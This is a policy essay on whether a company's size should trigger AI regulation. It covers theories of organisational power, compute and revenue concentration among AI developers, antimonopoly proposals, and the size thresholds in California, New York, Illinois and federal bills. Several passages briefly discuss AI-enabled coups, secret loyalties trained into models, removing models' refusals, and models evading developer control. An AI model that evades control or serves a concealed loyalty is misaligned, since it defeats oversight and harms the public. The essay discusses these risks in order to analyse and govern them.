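|---|---|---|
| Michels | People who must decide together | Number of staff |
| Weber | Range and difficulty of tasks | No standard figure |
| Engels | Machinery that must run in step | Cluster size in FLOP/s |
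| Illich | Energy use and dependence on a product | Electrical power, or users with no alternative |

A consultancy with 100,000 staff and no chips is much larger than a developer with 400 staff and 100,000 chips by Michels's measure, but much smaller by Engels's. We therefore can't tell which of them to regulate from the conclusion that "size should trigger obligations". Evidence for one version of the claim is also not evidence for the others. Michels's study of a political party, for example, doesn't support a threshold in FLOP/s.

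The tradition from Engels to Illich doesn't show how a developer's power varies with its revenue or chips. A lawmaker can therefore choose a size threshold for convenience, but can't claim to have derived it from the argument. Deriving one wouldn't require finding the exact point at which power changes in kind, but it would require a rough idea of how power varies with size. Governments that set a minimum driving age, for example, know roughly how crash rates vary with age.

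The argument can help decide which duties suit a large developer. If power is impersonal, the people subject to it lack warning, reasons and somebody to complain to. Rules could require a developer to give customers six months' notice before retiring a model, and to name a person with authority to reverse an automated decision. McKenna and Hartzog similarly stress that taking scale seriously is not necessarily an argument for more regulation, and may have more to do with how to regulate than whether to. They also doubt that lawsuits designed to compensate individuals will fix harms that only emerge in the aggregate. Duties as light as notice and a named contact would also do little damage if the threshold turned out to be wrong.

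### When AI replaces the staff

The mills, parties and bureaucracies that Engels, Michels and Weber described all contained many people. A large staff makes an organisation's leaders powerful, but it also restrains them, because employees can refuse, delay, resign or talk to a journalist. *AI-Enabled Coups*, discussed above, relies on the same fact about armies and governments.

Suppose the head of a company wants to do something plainly illegitimate, such as secretly using its model to influence an election, and each person whose help is needed has an independent 1% chance of exposing the scheme. If it takes 1,000 people, the chance that at least one exposes it is 1 − 0.99^1000, or more than 99.99%. If AI systems do most of the work and only 20 people are needed, the chance falls to 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%. The company's revenue, computing and reach among voters may be the same in both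 cases.

In 1964, Mumford argued that the great weakness of earlier authoritarian systems was their reliance on human beings, who sometimes disobeyed and had purposes of their own, and that automation had overcome it. Loeb explains in *From Megatechnic Bribe to Megatechnic Blackmail* that Mumford later wrote of a "megamachine", a vast organisation that had once used people as its parts and could now do without them. Loeb reads Mumford's warnings about computers as a forecast that those who already had power would consolidate control. Mumford wrote in a letter that people's whole lives would be in the hands of those who control the system, which is hard to reconcile with his earlier claim that nobody controls it and even the managers are trapped.

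Weber's account can explain how power can be both impersonal and concentrated. He argues that a bureaucracy is easy to take over because it is impersonal. Feudal followers were loyal to a particular lord, but officials are loyal to their office, so they will work for whoever is in charge. An invading army can keep a country's civil service running by replacing a few senior officials. When Bismarck left office after many years as German chancellor, he was surprised that the ministers he had made dependent on him carried on much as before. The same organisation can therefore treat the public impersonally and still be a personal instrument of its head. For example, users of an AI service may deal only with rules that one executive can rewrite overnight.

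Weber's examples also suggest that the calculation above overstates the protection human staff provide. Their chances of refusing are not independent, since people are influenced by what their colleagues do, and most officials keep working under new rulers out of habit. Weber describes the individual bureaucrat as a small cog who can neither start nor stop the mechanism. But his examples mostly concern routine administration. Collecting taxes under an occupier is easier to excuse than helping to rig an election, so staff are more likely to refuse the kind of order that matters most here.

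AI systems might also refuse illegitimate orders. A developer could train its models to reject such orders from anyone, including its own executives, and this safeguard would remain after the staff were gone. The published tests are only modestly encouraging, since Martorell and colleagues found that models refused fewer than half of requests to take power from a whole society. Whoever controls the training could also remove the models' reluctance more easily than that of a thousand employees.

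If AI does replace the staff, the argument from scale would hold only for people outside the organization. Large technical systems would still make them dependent and subject them to impersonal rule, much as Engels and Mumford expected. Inside the organization, whoever gives the orders would need fewer people's cooperation, and their power would become more personal. A rule that no single executive may change the instructions of a widely used model without a second person's approval might restrain that person, though notice periods and rights of appeal would not.

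Headcount then becomes a misleading measure of size. If a developer shrinks from 3,000 employees to 150 while its revenue and computing capacity double, a threshold of 500 employees would stop covering it, even though far fewer people would be left to object to what its leaders were doing.

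## Whether scale concentrates power in the AI industry

Revenue is growing much faster than staff at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Financial Express's *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026), an account of the company's prospectus for selling shares to the public, reports that revenue in the year to September 2026 was about 13 times the previous year's, while the number of employees rose about 2.7-fold, to 5,300.

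Scale concentrates power in AI only if being large helps a developer gain an advantage over smaller ones, and that advantage lets it impose its will on people outside the company. One company's growth is not enough to show this. There is much better evidence for the first claim than for the second.

### Why size pays

A developer has to pay for a model before anyone uses it. It buys or rents chips, runs many experiments and trains the final version, and these steps cost the same whether ten people use the result or a billion. Suppose two developers each spend $5 billion on a model and then $50 a year to serve each user. In the first year, a developer with 10 million users would spend $550 per user, and one with 500 million would spend $60. If the smaller developer also charged $60, it would lose $490 on every user that year.

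Ordinary software has even stronger economies of scale than AI, because another copy costs almost nothing, while an AI model has to perform new calculations for every answer. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that OpenAI used roughly half its computing in 2025 for research and training and the rest to serve users. Adding customers spreads the cost of research and training over more people, but it increases the cost of serving them.

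The economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra analysed this cost structure in *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024). They described competition among the leading developers as fierce, but expected economies of scale and of *scope* to push the market towards concentration. Economies of scope arise because one general model can draft contracts, write code and answer patients' questions, so its developer recovers the training cost from several industries. Korinek and Vipra worried mainly that the market might *tip*, meaning that a small lead grows until one firm has nearly all the customers, and that companies that own several stages of production might use one stage to favour their own products at the next.

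Tipping requires a feedback loop in which a better model attracts customers, their payments buy more computing, and the computing makes the next model better. Anthropic's accounts clearly show the second step, in which revenue pays for computing. Its revenue was $4.59 billion in all of 2025, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026), and $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts its spending on computing and infrastructure in that quarter at nearly $10 billion, more than half of its revenue.

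Investors let developers run the loop before they have the revenue to pay for it. Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing, which is more than 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) uses the company as a test case and concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth. Easy finance speeds up the loop, but it also means the loop protects the leader less, since a newcomer with good prospects can buy computing with money it has not yet earned.

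More computing improves AI models with diminishing returns. Performance tends to follow a power law, so each further gain of the same size takes several times as much computing as the last. A rival with half the leader's computing therefore trails by less than half in performance. If both companies quadruple their computing every year, as Epoch AI estimates OpenAI did in 2024 and 2025, the rival reaches the leader's present level in six months. A rival with a tenth of the computing needs about 20 months. These figures assume that both companies use their chips equally well, which they may not, but they show that a company with much less computing can be only a fairly short time behind. A six-month lead may be harmless in a market for office software, but it could be decisive if the leading company's AI systems have begun to improve themselves.

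### When headquarters can know what the manager knows

The loop applies to companies that make AI. AI might also make the companies that use it larger, by removing one of the oldest reasons large organisations work badly.

In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that no central planner could run an economy well, because the necessary knowledge is scattered among people on the spot, who cannot put much of it into words. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, ask how this argument changes once AI can extract such knowledge and send it to headquarters.

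The model has a headquarters and two local managers, such as the managers of two cafés in a chain. Either headquarters owns both cafés or each manager owns her own. Ownership matters because no contract can cover everything in advance. Each party decides how much effort to put in, for example in learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat, based on what it could get when they later divide the proceeds. A manager who owns her café can threaten to run it alone.

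Two numbers decide which arrangement produces more. The *coordination multiplier*, λ, is how many times more valuable a manager's extra effort becomes when headquarters directs both cafés together. The *autonomy* parameter, α, runs from 0 to 1 and is the fraction of the value of her effort that she could realise without headquarters. Write v for the value her extra effort creates when she works with headquarters and her own café only. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig divide the proceeds by the Shapley value, a standard rule that pays each party its average contribution over all the orders in which the parties could join. Apart from a term that is the same either way, the manager's reward for extra effort is then:

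- λv/6 if headquarters owns the cafés
- v/6 + αv/2 if she owns hers

The first is larger when λ > 1 + 3α. Headquarters always has a stronger incentive when it is the owner, so central ownership produces more in total whenever this inequality holds. If a manager could realise a fifth of the value alone (α = 0.2), the inequality holds when coordination makes her effort more than 1.6 times as valuable.

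Hayek's argument applies when the manager cannot pass on what she knows. The café is then worth nothing to headquarters without her, so owning it adds nothing to headquarters' incentives and weakens hers. Local ownership therefore always produces more. AI changes this result by turning her knowledge into data. Walmart's headquarters, for example, can work out from till records what a shopkeeper once knew about his customers' taste in ice cream. A buyer can then acquire the knowledge along with the café, and the inequality above applies again.

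Headquarters also has limited attention. If it can keep track of only K of N cafés, central ownership is worthwhile only when the coordination multiplier λ exceeds (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)). With 100 cafés and the same α of 0.2, λ must exceed about 4.8 if headquarters can follow 25 cafés, but only about 1.2 if it can follow all 100. More processing capacity therefore makes central ownership worthwhile at smaller gains from coordination.

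The model compares total output, and central ownership could leave everyone richer. But it can also shift power towards the centre, because the manager loses the option of operating independently, which would have allowed her to refuse an instruction.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's evidence comes mostly from older information technology. In the 1980s Mrs. Fields Cookies used a central computer system to tell its shops when to mix dough and call in extra staff. From 1987 Walmart linked its stores by satellite, and central managers chose what each store stocked. The share of US retail sales going to the four largest firms rose from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. Much else changed in retailing over those decades, so the rise is consistent with the theory but does not show that it is correct. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also caution that past trends may not predict the effects of more powerful AI.

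Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also list conditions that favour local control. Some situations are too rare to leave much data, some decisions depend on reading a person's face, and others cannot wait for distant instructions, such as those a rover makes on Mars. Merger rules, data-portability laws and professional licensing can keep decisions dispersed even where centralising them would be cheaper. An AI system that gives a café manager everything headquarters knows may also make local ownership workable where it used to fail. They expect most of these exceptions to shrink as AI improves.

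Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, gave a more political version of the argument in "Balance of power" (December 2025). If twice the resources bring more than twice the progress, the largest actor's lead grows every year. He argued that two natural limits used to prevent this. Large organisations wasted much of their effort on internal communication and conflict, and their knowledge leaked out as staff left and rivals copied them. He wrote that automation reduces that waste, and that proprietary technology reduces the leaks, because customers can use a product without being able to inspect or alter it. Buterin wants to spread control of technology more widely, for example by requiring products to work with those of competitors.

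If these writers are right, some of the companies that AI makes powerful will be retailers, banks or logistics firms that have never trained a large model. A law that covers only AI developers would not apply to them, even if it measured size well.

### How large the giants are, and how secure

The largest owners of AI chips are the *hyperscalers*, the companies with the biggest networks of data centres. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Google alone had about a quarter, and all Chinese companies together had just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips and computing they rent abroad. *AI's compute wars* (Axios, April 2026) put the hyperscalers' expected capital spending on AI for 2026 at nearly $700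 billion. A one-gigawatt data centre costs about $38 billion up front, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, and few companies can risk that much on a single site.

The companies that use the most computing to develop AI are a different group. Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025 are in H100-equivalents, which express computing power as a number of Nvidia's H100 chips:

| Developer | Median estimate | 90% interval |
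|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of this hardware. They rent it, mainly from hyperscalers, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* attributes rented computing to the hardware's owner. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five developers in the table used less than half of the world's AI computing. The rest ran recommendation systems, smaller developers' models and other workloads. Whether computing looks concentrated therefore depends partly on whether one counts owners or users.

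The largest users of computing hold a rising share of it. OpenAI and Anthropic together had perhaps 15% to 20% of the computing in operation at the end of 2025. Epoch AI supposes that two companies start with a combined 20% and quadruple their computing every year while the world total triples. Their share would double in about two and a half years and reach 80% within five. Epoch AI offers this as an illustration, not a forecast. Spending on AI infrastructure is already close to $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output, and the leaders could not keep growing faster than the total for long.

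The ranking of the leading AI companies is far from settled. In 2023 Anthropic spent only $433 million on computing. Epoch AI calculated that after each company passed $1 billion in annualised revenue, Anthropic's revenue grew tenfold a year and OpenAI's 3.4-fold, although Anthropic's growth had since slowed to about sevenfold. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that Anthropic's growth slowed further and that the company returned to an operating loss. A market in which the second company can grow this fast has not tipped, though it could still tip towards a different leader.

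The leaders also face competition from open-weight models. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found that since January 2026 the best of these had trailed the best closed models by four months, slightly more than in October 2025. In cyber capabilities the lag was six to seven months, and the leading open-weight model came from Z.ai, a Chinese company. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. A developer can evidently come close to the frontier without the revenue of the largest companies.

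These lags compare models that outsiders can test. If the leading developers have much better systems that only their own staff use, a lag of four months understates their lead, and the lead in those internal systems matters most for a seizure of power. A four-month lag is also little help to a customer who lacks the chips to run a large open model.

Observers disagree about whether AI will keep relying on large data centres. In a July article, *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important* (2026), the security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders raise the possibility that demand for central computing will fall as developers make capable models small enough to run on personal devices. Barak notes in *All Watched Over* (2026) that the personal computer displaced the mainframes of the 1960s, but that AI has so far moved towards larger systems in larger data centres.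 Both could be right if the cost of any given ability keeps falling while the best available model keeps getting more expensive. Ordinary users would then depend less on the largest developers, while anyone who needed the best model would depend on them more.

On present evidence, size gives AI developers an advantage. AI development has so far produced a small group of very large companies whose ranking changes. The chip owners that supply them are a larger group, and their position looks steadier.

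### From resources to influence

Weber defines power as getting one's way despite resistance, so a dispute is better evidence of power than a company's finances. Schneier and Sanders describe one in Saline, a Michigan township of 3,000 people, where local officials voted against a data centre backed by OpenAI and Oracle. The developers sued, the township settled, and construction is going ahead.

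But local opposition elsewhere has blocked or delayed dozens of projects worth billions of dollars, according to Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026). Schneier and Sanders think most of these victories come against speculative proposals that might have failed anyway, while well-funded projects at an advanced stage tend to survive. If so, money does help a developer overcome resistance, though the projects also differ in how far planning had gone before anyone objected.

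AI companies and their allies spend more on national politics, but the results are less clear. The Nation (2026) cites a *New York Times* projection that they would spend at least $150 million on the 2026 midterm elections. Much of the money goes through super PACs, committees that may spend without limit if they do not coordinate with a candidate. Brookings notes that employee-led groups arguing for stronger oversight have far smaller budgets.

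The projected $150 million is about 0.02 per cent of the industry's $700 billion in capital spending. A company doesn't need to be as large as a hyperscaler to afford a super PAC, and a wealthy founder could pay for one personally. The ten richest chief executives and founders in AI and technology were worth a combined $2.5 trillion at the end of 2025. Disclosure rules for political spending therefore identify those who buy political influence more directly than a revenue threshold would, whatever the size of their company.

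Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe another route to concentrated power, which depends more on a firm's position than on its spending. When people use AI systems to search, summarise and select the news, the companies that run those systems gain influence over public debate. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig conclude that the political danger depends less on centralisation itself than on whether anyone can hold the resulting power to account.

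Customers may also become dependent on a developer. At the end of September 2026, more than 11,900 customers had each paid Anthropic at least $100,000 over the previous year, up from about 950 a year earlier. More than half of these large customers used both its developer platform and at least one of its own applications, compared with around 30% at the end of 2025. Companies that build on several of a supplier's products usually find it harder to leave. However, these figures measure how much customers buy, and don't distinguish satisfied customers who could easily switch from those who are trapped.

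Governments have tried to avoid relying on one supplier. In July 2025 the US Department of Defense announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. With four suppliers, no single company can easily dictate terms to the department, provided the department's systems can switch between models. But $200 million is a small part of what Anthropic now earns in a quarter, so threatening to cancel a contract of that size would put little financial pressure on the company.

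AI companies also depend on one another. In January 2025, staff of the US Federal Trade Commission reported on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. In return for investing, the cloud companies received equity or a share of revenue, some rights of consultation, control or exclusivity, and access to sensitive technical and business information. The developers agreed to spend much of the money on their investors' cloud services. The staff warned that such terms could make it costly for a developer to change cloud providers and could leave other developers short of chips and skilled engineers. The staff did not conclude that the partnerships broke the law.

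A cloud company could do a developer great harm by threatening to withhold computing, although Anthropic has since spread its purchases among several providers and even rents an entire data centre from its rival xAI. Cloud companies also depend on developers. Amazon and Google have built data centres partly because Anthropic promised them payments, and they would suffer if it failed. Assessing this mutual dependence requires reading the contracts, because it does not show up in Anthropic's revenue.

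### The antimonopoly case

In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, the legal scholars Narechania and Sitaraman divide the industry into four layers: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. Applications look competitive, with new companies appearing constantly, but they depend on layers that a few firms dominate. Nvidia had an estimated 80% to 95% of the market for the graphics chips used in AI. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all of the most advanced chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines needed to produce them. Three firms lead in cloud computing.

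Narechania and Sitaraman argue that this structure raises prices, discourages invention, makes supply fragile and gives a few companies too much influence over public debate. They doubt that ordinary antitrust enforcement can solve these problems. Courts decide cases one at a time, often years after the conduct, which gives companies time to entrench themselves, and American judges have narrowed the relevant doctrines over four decades. They prefer rules like those governments have long applied to railways and utilities. A *separation* rule, for example, might bar a cloud provider from selling models that compete with its customers' models, while a *nondiscrimination* rule would require it to offer those customers the same terms as its own model division. They also suggest publicly run computing and user-owned cooperatives.

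They expect open models to help only a little, since anyone who runs one still needs chips and usually a cloud provider. The market has changed somewhat since they wrote. Google's TPU chips now give it the computing power of almost 4 million H100s, most of its total, and the computing power of TPUs shipped doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. Nvidia therefore faces stronger competition, but it comes from Google, which already owns more AI computing power than any other company.

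*Artificial Power* (AI Now Institute, 2025) argues from recent history that the established technology companies have largely kept their position. In 2023 it seemed that newcomers such as OpenAI and Anthropic might displace them, but two years later Microsoft was backing OpenAI, and Amazon and Google were backing Anthropic. The report also claimed that no profitable use of AI was on the horizon. Anthropic's operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 counts against that, though the company lost $567 million in the third. The point about backing is stronger, because a newcomer that needs an incumbent's money and chips is a poor check on that incumbent.

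Schneier and Sanders go furthest, calling the concentration of wealth and power in AI companies the greatest existential risk society faces today. They give little evidence for ranking it above every other danger. They want taxes on AI computing, public financing of elections and publicly controlled AI. These proposals have an advantage over a size threshold because each targets a particular way of turning resources into power.

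The usual reply is that several large rivals restrain one another. Barak, who works on AI safety, wants no government, company or AI system to have a monopoly on intelligence, and compares this with the checks and balances of the US constitution. Such rivalry was visible in a Democratic congressional primary in New York, where committees linked to Anthropic and to OpenAI each spent millions on opposite sides of the argument over AI safety. Voters at least heard both positions, and neither company could count on getting its way.

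Schneier and Sanders regard the two as bitter commercial rivals who are fundamentally on the same side politically, since both benefit when the public believes their products are all-powerful. Even if they are wrong about that motive, competitors restrain each other where their interests conflict, as they do over prices, staff and some kinds of regulation, but are unlikely to do so over interests they share, such as low taxes on computing or permission to build data centres. Rivals who invest in one another or rent each other's chips will share more interests than their competing products suggest.

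### Three giants or one

The antimonopoly writers are mostly concerned with how an industry is divided, whereas a size threshold measures one company at a time. A few invented industries show how far apart the two can be. The last column gives the Herfindahl–Hirschman index of market concentration:

| Industry | Firms above $50 billion in revenue | Index |
|---|---|---|
| One firm with $60 billion | 1 | 10,000 |
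| Three firms with $60 billion each | 3 | 3,333 |
| Ten firms with $60 billion each | 10 | 1,000 |
| One firm with $2 billion | 0 | 10,000 |

A threshold of $50 billion treats every firm in the first three industries identically, although customers in the first have no alternative supplier and customers in the third have nine. It also misses the monopolist in the last industry. A firm's size can also grow much faster than its share. OpenAI's computing roughly quadrupled in 2025, but its share of the world total rose by only about a third because that total tripled.

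The remedies differ too. Customers of a monopolist need guaranteed access, supervised terms or a public alternative. With three giants, a regulator can do more by making it easy to switch between them, blocking mergers and identifying suppliers that all three share. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* points out that several models may depend on the same cloud or chip supplier, so three apparent choices can fail together. Splitting each giant in two would halve the index to 1,667 but still leave six companies with $30 billion each.

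Lawmakers could use market share as the trigger instead. To calculate a developer's share, they would have to define the market and get figures from every competitor. A developer might also come under new duties only because a rival went bankrupt. The EU's Digital Markets Act combines measures of size with a test of whether other businesses rely on the company to reach their customers. That test comes closer to measuring dependence than size or market share does.

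Absolute size may still matter when an AI company faces a small opponent. The existence of Google and Anthropic didn't help Saline once OpenAI and Oracle's developers had sued it, and a perfectly competitive AI industry might have treated the township the same way. But this argument supports a threshold far below the size of today's largest AI companies, because a company with a hundredth of Anthropic's revenue could also afford to sue a township of 3,000 people.

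## Organisational size as a trigger

California, New York and Illinois place the heaviest safety duties on AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Lawmakers chose that figure to protect against disasters without burdening small firms with the cost. They did not base it on how rich a company must be to overpower a township like Saline.

A size threshold chosen for that purpose may still help limit concentrated power. To find out, we need to look at the reasons for regulating companies at all, and then at what the existing thresholds cover.

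### Why regulate the company

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) make the fullest case for entity-based regulation of AI. They think rules for the most advanced, or "frontier", systems should cover large developers rather than particular models or uses. Their sample trigger is spending more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or planning to spend that much in the current one. They estimate that five to ten American firms are building frontier systems.

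One argument for using organisational size as a trigger is that models change faster than companies. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models according to their training compute. In the same month, OpenAI released o1, which gives better answers when it has longer to reason. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at coding, yet it almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold. The list of companies able to build such a model changes more slowly, and legislators without technical training can follow it.

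A law that requires a safety report for each new model also has to define what counts as new, which is hard because developers adjust existing models, combine them and attach other software to them. If the law covers the company instead, a regulator can require a report every few months on any new capabilities the company has found in whatever it is training, storing or selling.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's third reason is that some risks don't come from any single model. They imagine a developer with a skilled autonomous agent that lacks knowledge of dangerous biology and a weaker model that has it. Each may be fairly safe alone, but together they could be dangerous. Other risks come from the organisation itself. A foreign government might steal an important algorithm, an employee might sabotage the safety systems, or the company might quietly abolish the committee meant to prevent such failures.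 They compare AI developers to banks, where a failure of internal process can suddenly make a safe product risky. By contrast, a drug maker's later conduct seldom makes a pill it has already produced more dangerous.

Ball and Ramakrishnan consider two objections. Companies might divide their spending among subsidiaries to stay below the threshold, but courts and regulators have long experience of looking through such arrangements, and with so few companies at the frontier an attempt would be obvious. Ball and Ramakrishnan take more seriously the objection that if dangerous capabilities spread to many smaller developers, a rule for large ones will miss them. They believe the largest developers would still need rules of their own, but admit that they have no very good answer for the smaller ones.

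### From catastrophic accidents to concentrated power

Ball and Ramakrishnan are worried about AI systems that deceive their developers, carry out cyberattacks or help someone make a biological weapon. They mention concentrated power only in passing, when they note that a high threshold spares small firms compliance costs that would otherwise push the market towards concentration, and when they ask which kinds of regulation would make "authoritarian capture" more likely. Neither point is about regulating a developer because of its own power.

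Ball and Ramakrishnan's argument about risks that belong to no single model also applies well to concentrated power. Whether one executive can rewrite a model's instructions, how many people can use the best internal system, and whether anyone checks the training process for secret loyalties are all facts about an organisation. Tests of the models it sells would not reveal them. But in their examples the company is usually the victim of a thief or saboteur, whereas in a coup the threat may be its head. They mention possibly requiring a chief risk officer who reports to the board, but that would restrain a chief executive only if the board could overrule him.

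The difficulty of deciding what counts as a new model also matters for concentrated power. A hospital keeps depending on the same AI supplier as one model replaces another, so a rule about the supplier fits the hospital's situation better than a rule about a single model.

Companies do change more slowly than models, but this is a weaker argument for a spending threshold. Anthropic spent only $433 million on computing in 2023. Unless its other research costs were even larger, the sample trigger would not have covered it that year, although it was already one of the leading developers.

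Research spending is a better sign of dangerous capabilities than of power. A company that spends $1 billion a year on general-purpose AI is probably trying to build a frontier model, because frontier models cost that much. The figure doesn't show whether the company's customers can leave or whether outsiders have equally good systems. A cloud provider that rents chips to every developer, or a retailer that uses AI to manage thousands of shops from headquarters, could become very powerful while spending little on such research.

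Ball and Ramakrishnan offer a good reason to impose duties on whole organisations, but much less reason to think that size identifies the organisations with too much power. They treat these as separate questions, and accept that a law could use a model's properties as the trigger and then regulate everything the developer does.

### The size tests in American law

Lawmakers have mostly taken that mixed approach. The earliest of the current laws, *California Senate Bill 53* (SB 53, 2025), applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations. Such a "frontier developer" counts as "large" if it and its affiliates together had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

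Every frontier developer in California must publish a short report with each new model it deploys, tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Large frontier developers must also publish a safety framework, comply with it, and regularly send the state summaries of any assessments they make of the risks from using their models internally.

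New York followed with the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. An earlier version covered only models whose computing cost more than $100 million and smaller models *distilled* from them, meaning trained to reproduce their abilities. Amendments in March 2026 removed both provisions and adopted California's language, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*. New York uses the same revenue threshold as California but also requires large developers to disclose their main owners.

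Illinois has also copied the definition, in its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). The governor signed it on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Unlike the other two laws, it requires large developers to undergo independent audits every year, starting in 2028.

A federal bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026), measures size by both revenue and spending and has two tiers. Large developers would have to publish a framework and undergo annual audits. Very large ones would also have to retain a licensed verification organisation with access to unredacted records at any time. Scott Franklin, a sponsor, said in a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte that tying coverage to research investment would limit the bill to a handful of companies. The bill would also override the three state laws on the subjects it covers,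 according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. The House referred the bill to two committees the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's record of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no further action by early September.

Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a framework that Anthropic published in June and a draft bill that it later shared privately with members of Congress. The framework would cover developers of very large models whose AI revenue or research spending is high enough.

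The size tests stood as follows in December 2026. Each applies only to developers that have also trained a very large model.

| Law or proposal | Size test | Status |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | Over $500 million revenue in the last calendar year | In force |
| RAISE Act, New York | Over $500 million revenue in the last calendar year | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| SB 315, Illinois | Over $500 million revenue in the last calendar year | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
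| H.R. 9925, large | Over $50 million revenue and at least $1 billion AI spending in 36 months | Bill, introduced 23 July 2026 |
| H.R. 9925, very large | Over $5 billion revenue and at least $10 billion AI spending in 36 months | Same bill |
| Anthropic's framework | Over $500 million AI revenue or over $1 billion AI research spending a year | Company proposal |

None of the six makes size a separate basis for obligations, so a company with a trillion dollars in revenue but no frontier model would have no duties under any of them.

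The tests also differ in how soon they cover a fast-growing developer. The state laws use figures from the previous calendar year. Suppose a developer earns $400 million in 2027 and then grows thirteenfold, as Anthropic did in the year to September 2026. It would earn $5.2 billion in 2028 but not count as large until January 2029. H.R. 9925 shortens this delay by recalculating the totals on the first day of every month, and the sample trigger in Ball and Ramakrishnan shortens it by including planned spending.

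California's Department of Technology has to review the definitions every year from January 2027 and recommend changes to the legislature. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) treats which companies the law should cover as one of the design choices the state still has to make. The federal bill would let a Commerce Department official raise the thresholds by regulation, but not lower them. If developers learned to build equally capable models for half the money, those that fell below the spending threshold would stay below it until Congress amended the law.

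The federal bill also counts spending on security and safety evaluation towards its thresholds. A developer just below $10 billion could therefore stay out of the top tier by cutting its safety budget. Few companies would do this deliberately, but Congress could easily remove the incentive by excluding such spending.

### The harms these laws name

The three state laws define catastrophic risk in nearly identical terms. The danger must be that a frontier model contributes, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. It must also arise in one of three ways:

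- The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It carries out a cyberattack, or acts in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

H.R. 9925 keeps the same figures and adds help with cyber weapons to the harms covered. According to Baker Botts, Anthropic's draft bill would let a court block a model that poses a foreseeable, near-term risk of harm on the same scale from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from control. None of these definitions counts concentrated power as a harm.

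Much of what people fear from concentrated power would therefore fall outside the laws. If a chief executive used an internal model to write persuasive propaganda and gain control of a legislature, nobody would be injured and no property would be damaged. An army's AI system that was secretly loyal to its developer might count as evading its user's control, but only if the expected result was mass casualties or enormous damage in one incident. Customers' growing dependence on a supplier would also fall outside the laws, because it is not an incident.

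The definitions are also lenient towards governments. All three state laws and the federal bill exclude risks from the federal government's lawful activity. In New York and Illinois, a developer must be a "person", which covers individuals, companies and other nongovernmental organisations, so a state's own laboratory appears to be exempt. A government that lawfully took over a developer could therefore reduce the developer's legal duties just as power became more concentrated.

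Some of SB 53's duties could still reduce the risk of concentrated power. A large developer's framework has to explain how it protects unreleased models from unauthorised modification, including by its own staff, and this protection would make it harder for an insider to add a secret loyalty. Officials could also learn from the summaries of internal risk that a developer has a system much more capable than anything on sale. But the summaries have to cover only catastrophic risk as the law defines it, so a developer could leave out the size of its lead.

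### Four developers under the California test

The effect of SB 53 is easiest to see by applying it to different kinds of developer:

| Developer | Model above 10^26 operations? | Revenue above $500 million? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory with no revenue | Yes | No | Frontier developer, basic duties |
| Leading commercial developer | Yes | Yes | Large frontier developer, full duties |
| Retailer with a small model | No | Yes | Not covered |
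| Efficient foreign laboratory | No | Depends on affiliates | Not covered |

Safe Superintelligence shows what the first kind can look like. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded it with two colleagues in 2024 to build superintelligent AI without selling anything first. According to press reports, it was valued at $32 billion in 2025, when it had about 20 employees. If a laboratory like this trained a model above the compute threshold and kept it for its own use, it wouldn't have to publish a model report, which the law requires only when a developer deploys a model. It also wouldn't have to send the state summaries of internal risks, which the law requires only from large developers. It would have to report critical safety incidents and not mislead anyone about catastrophic risk, but little else in the law's reporting rules would apply.

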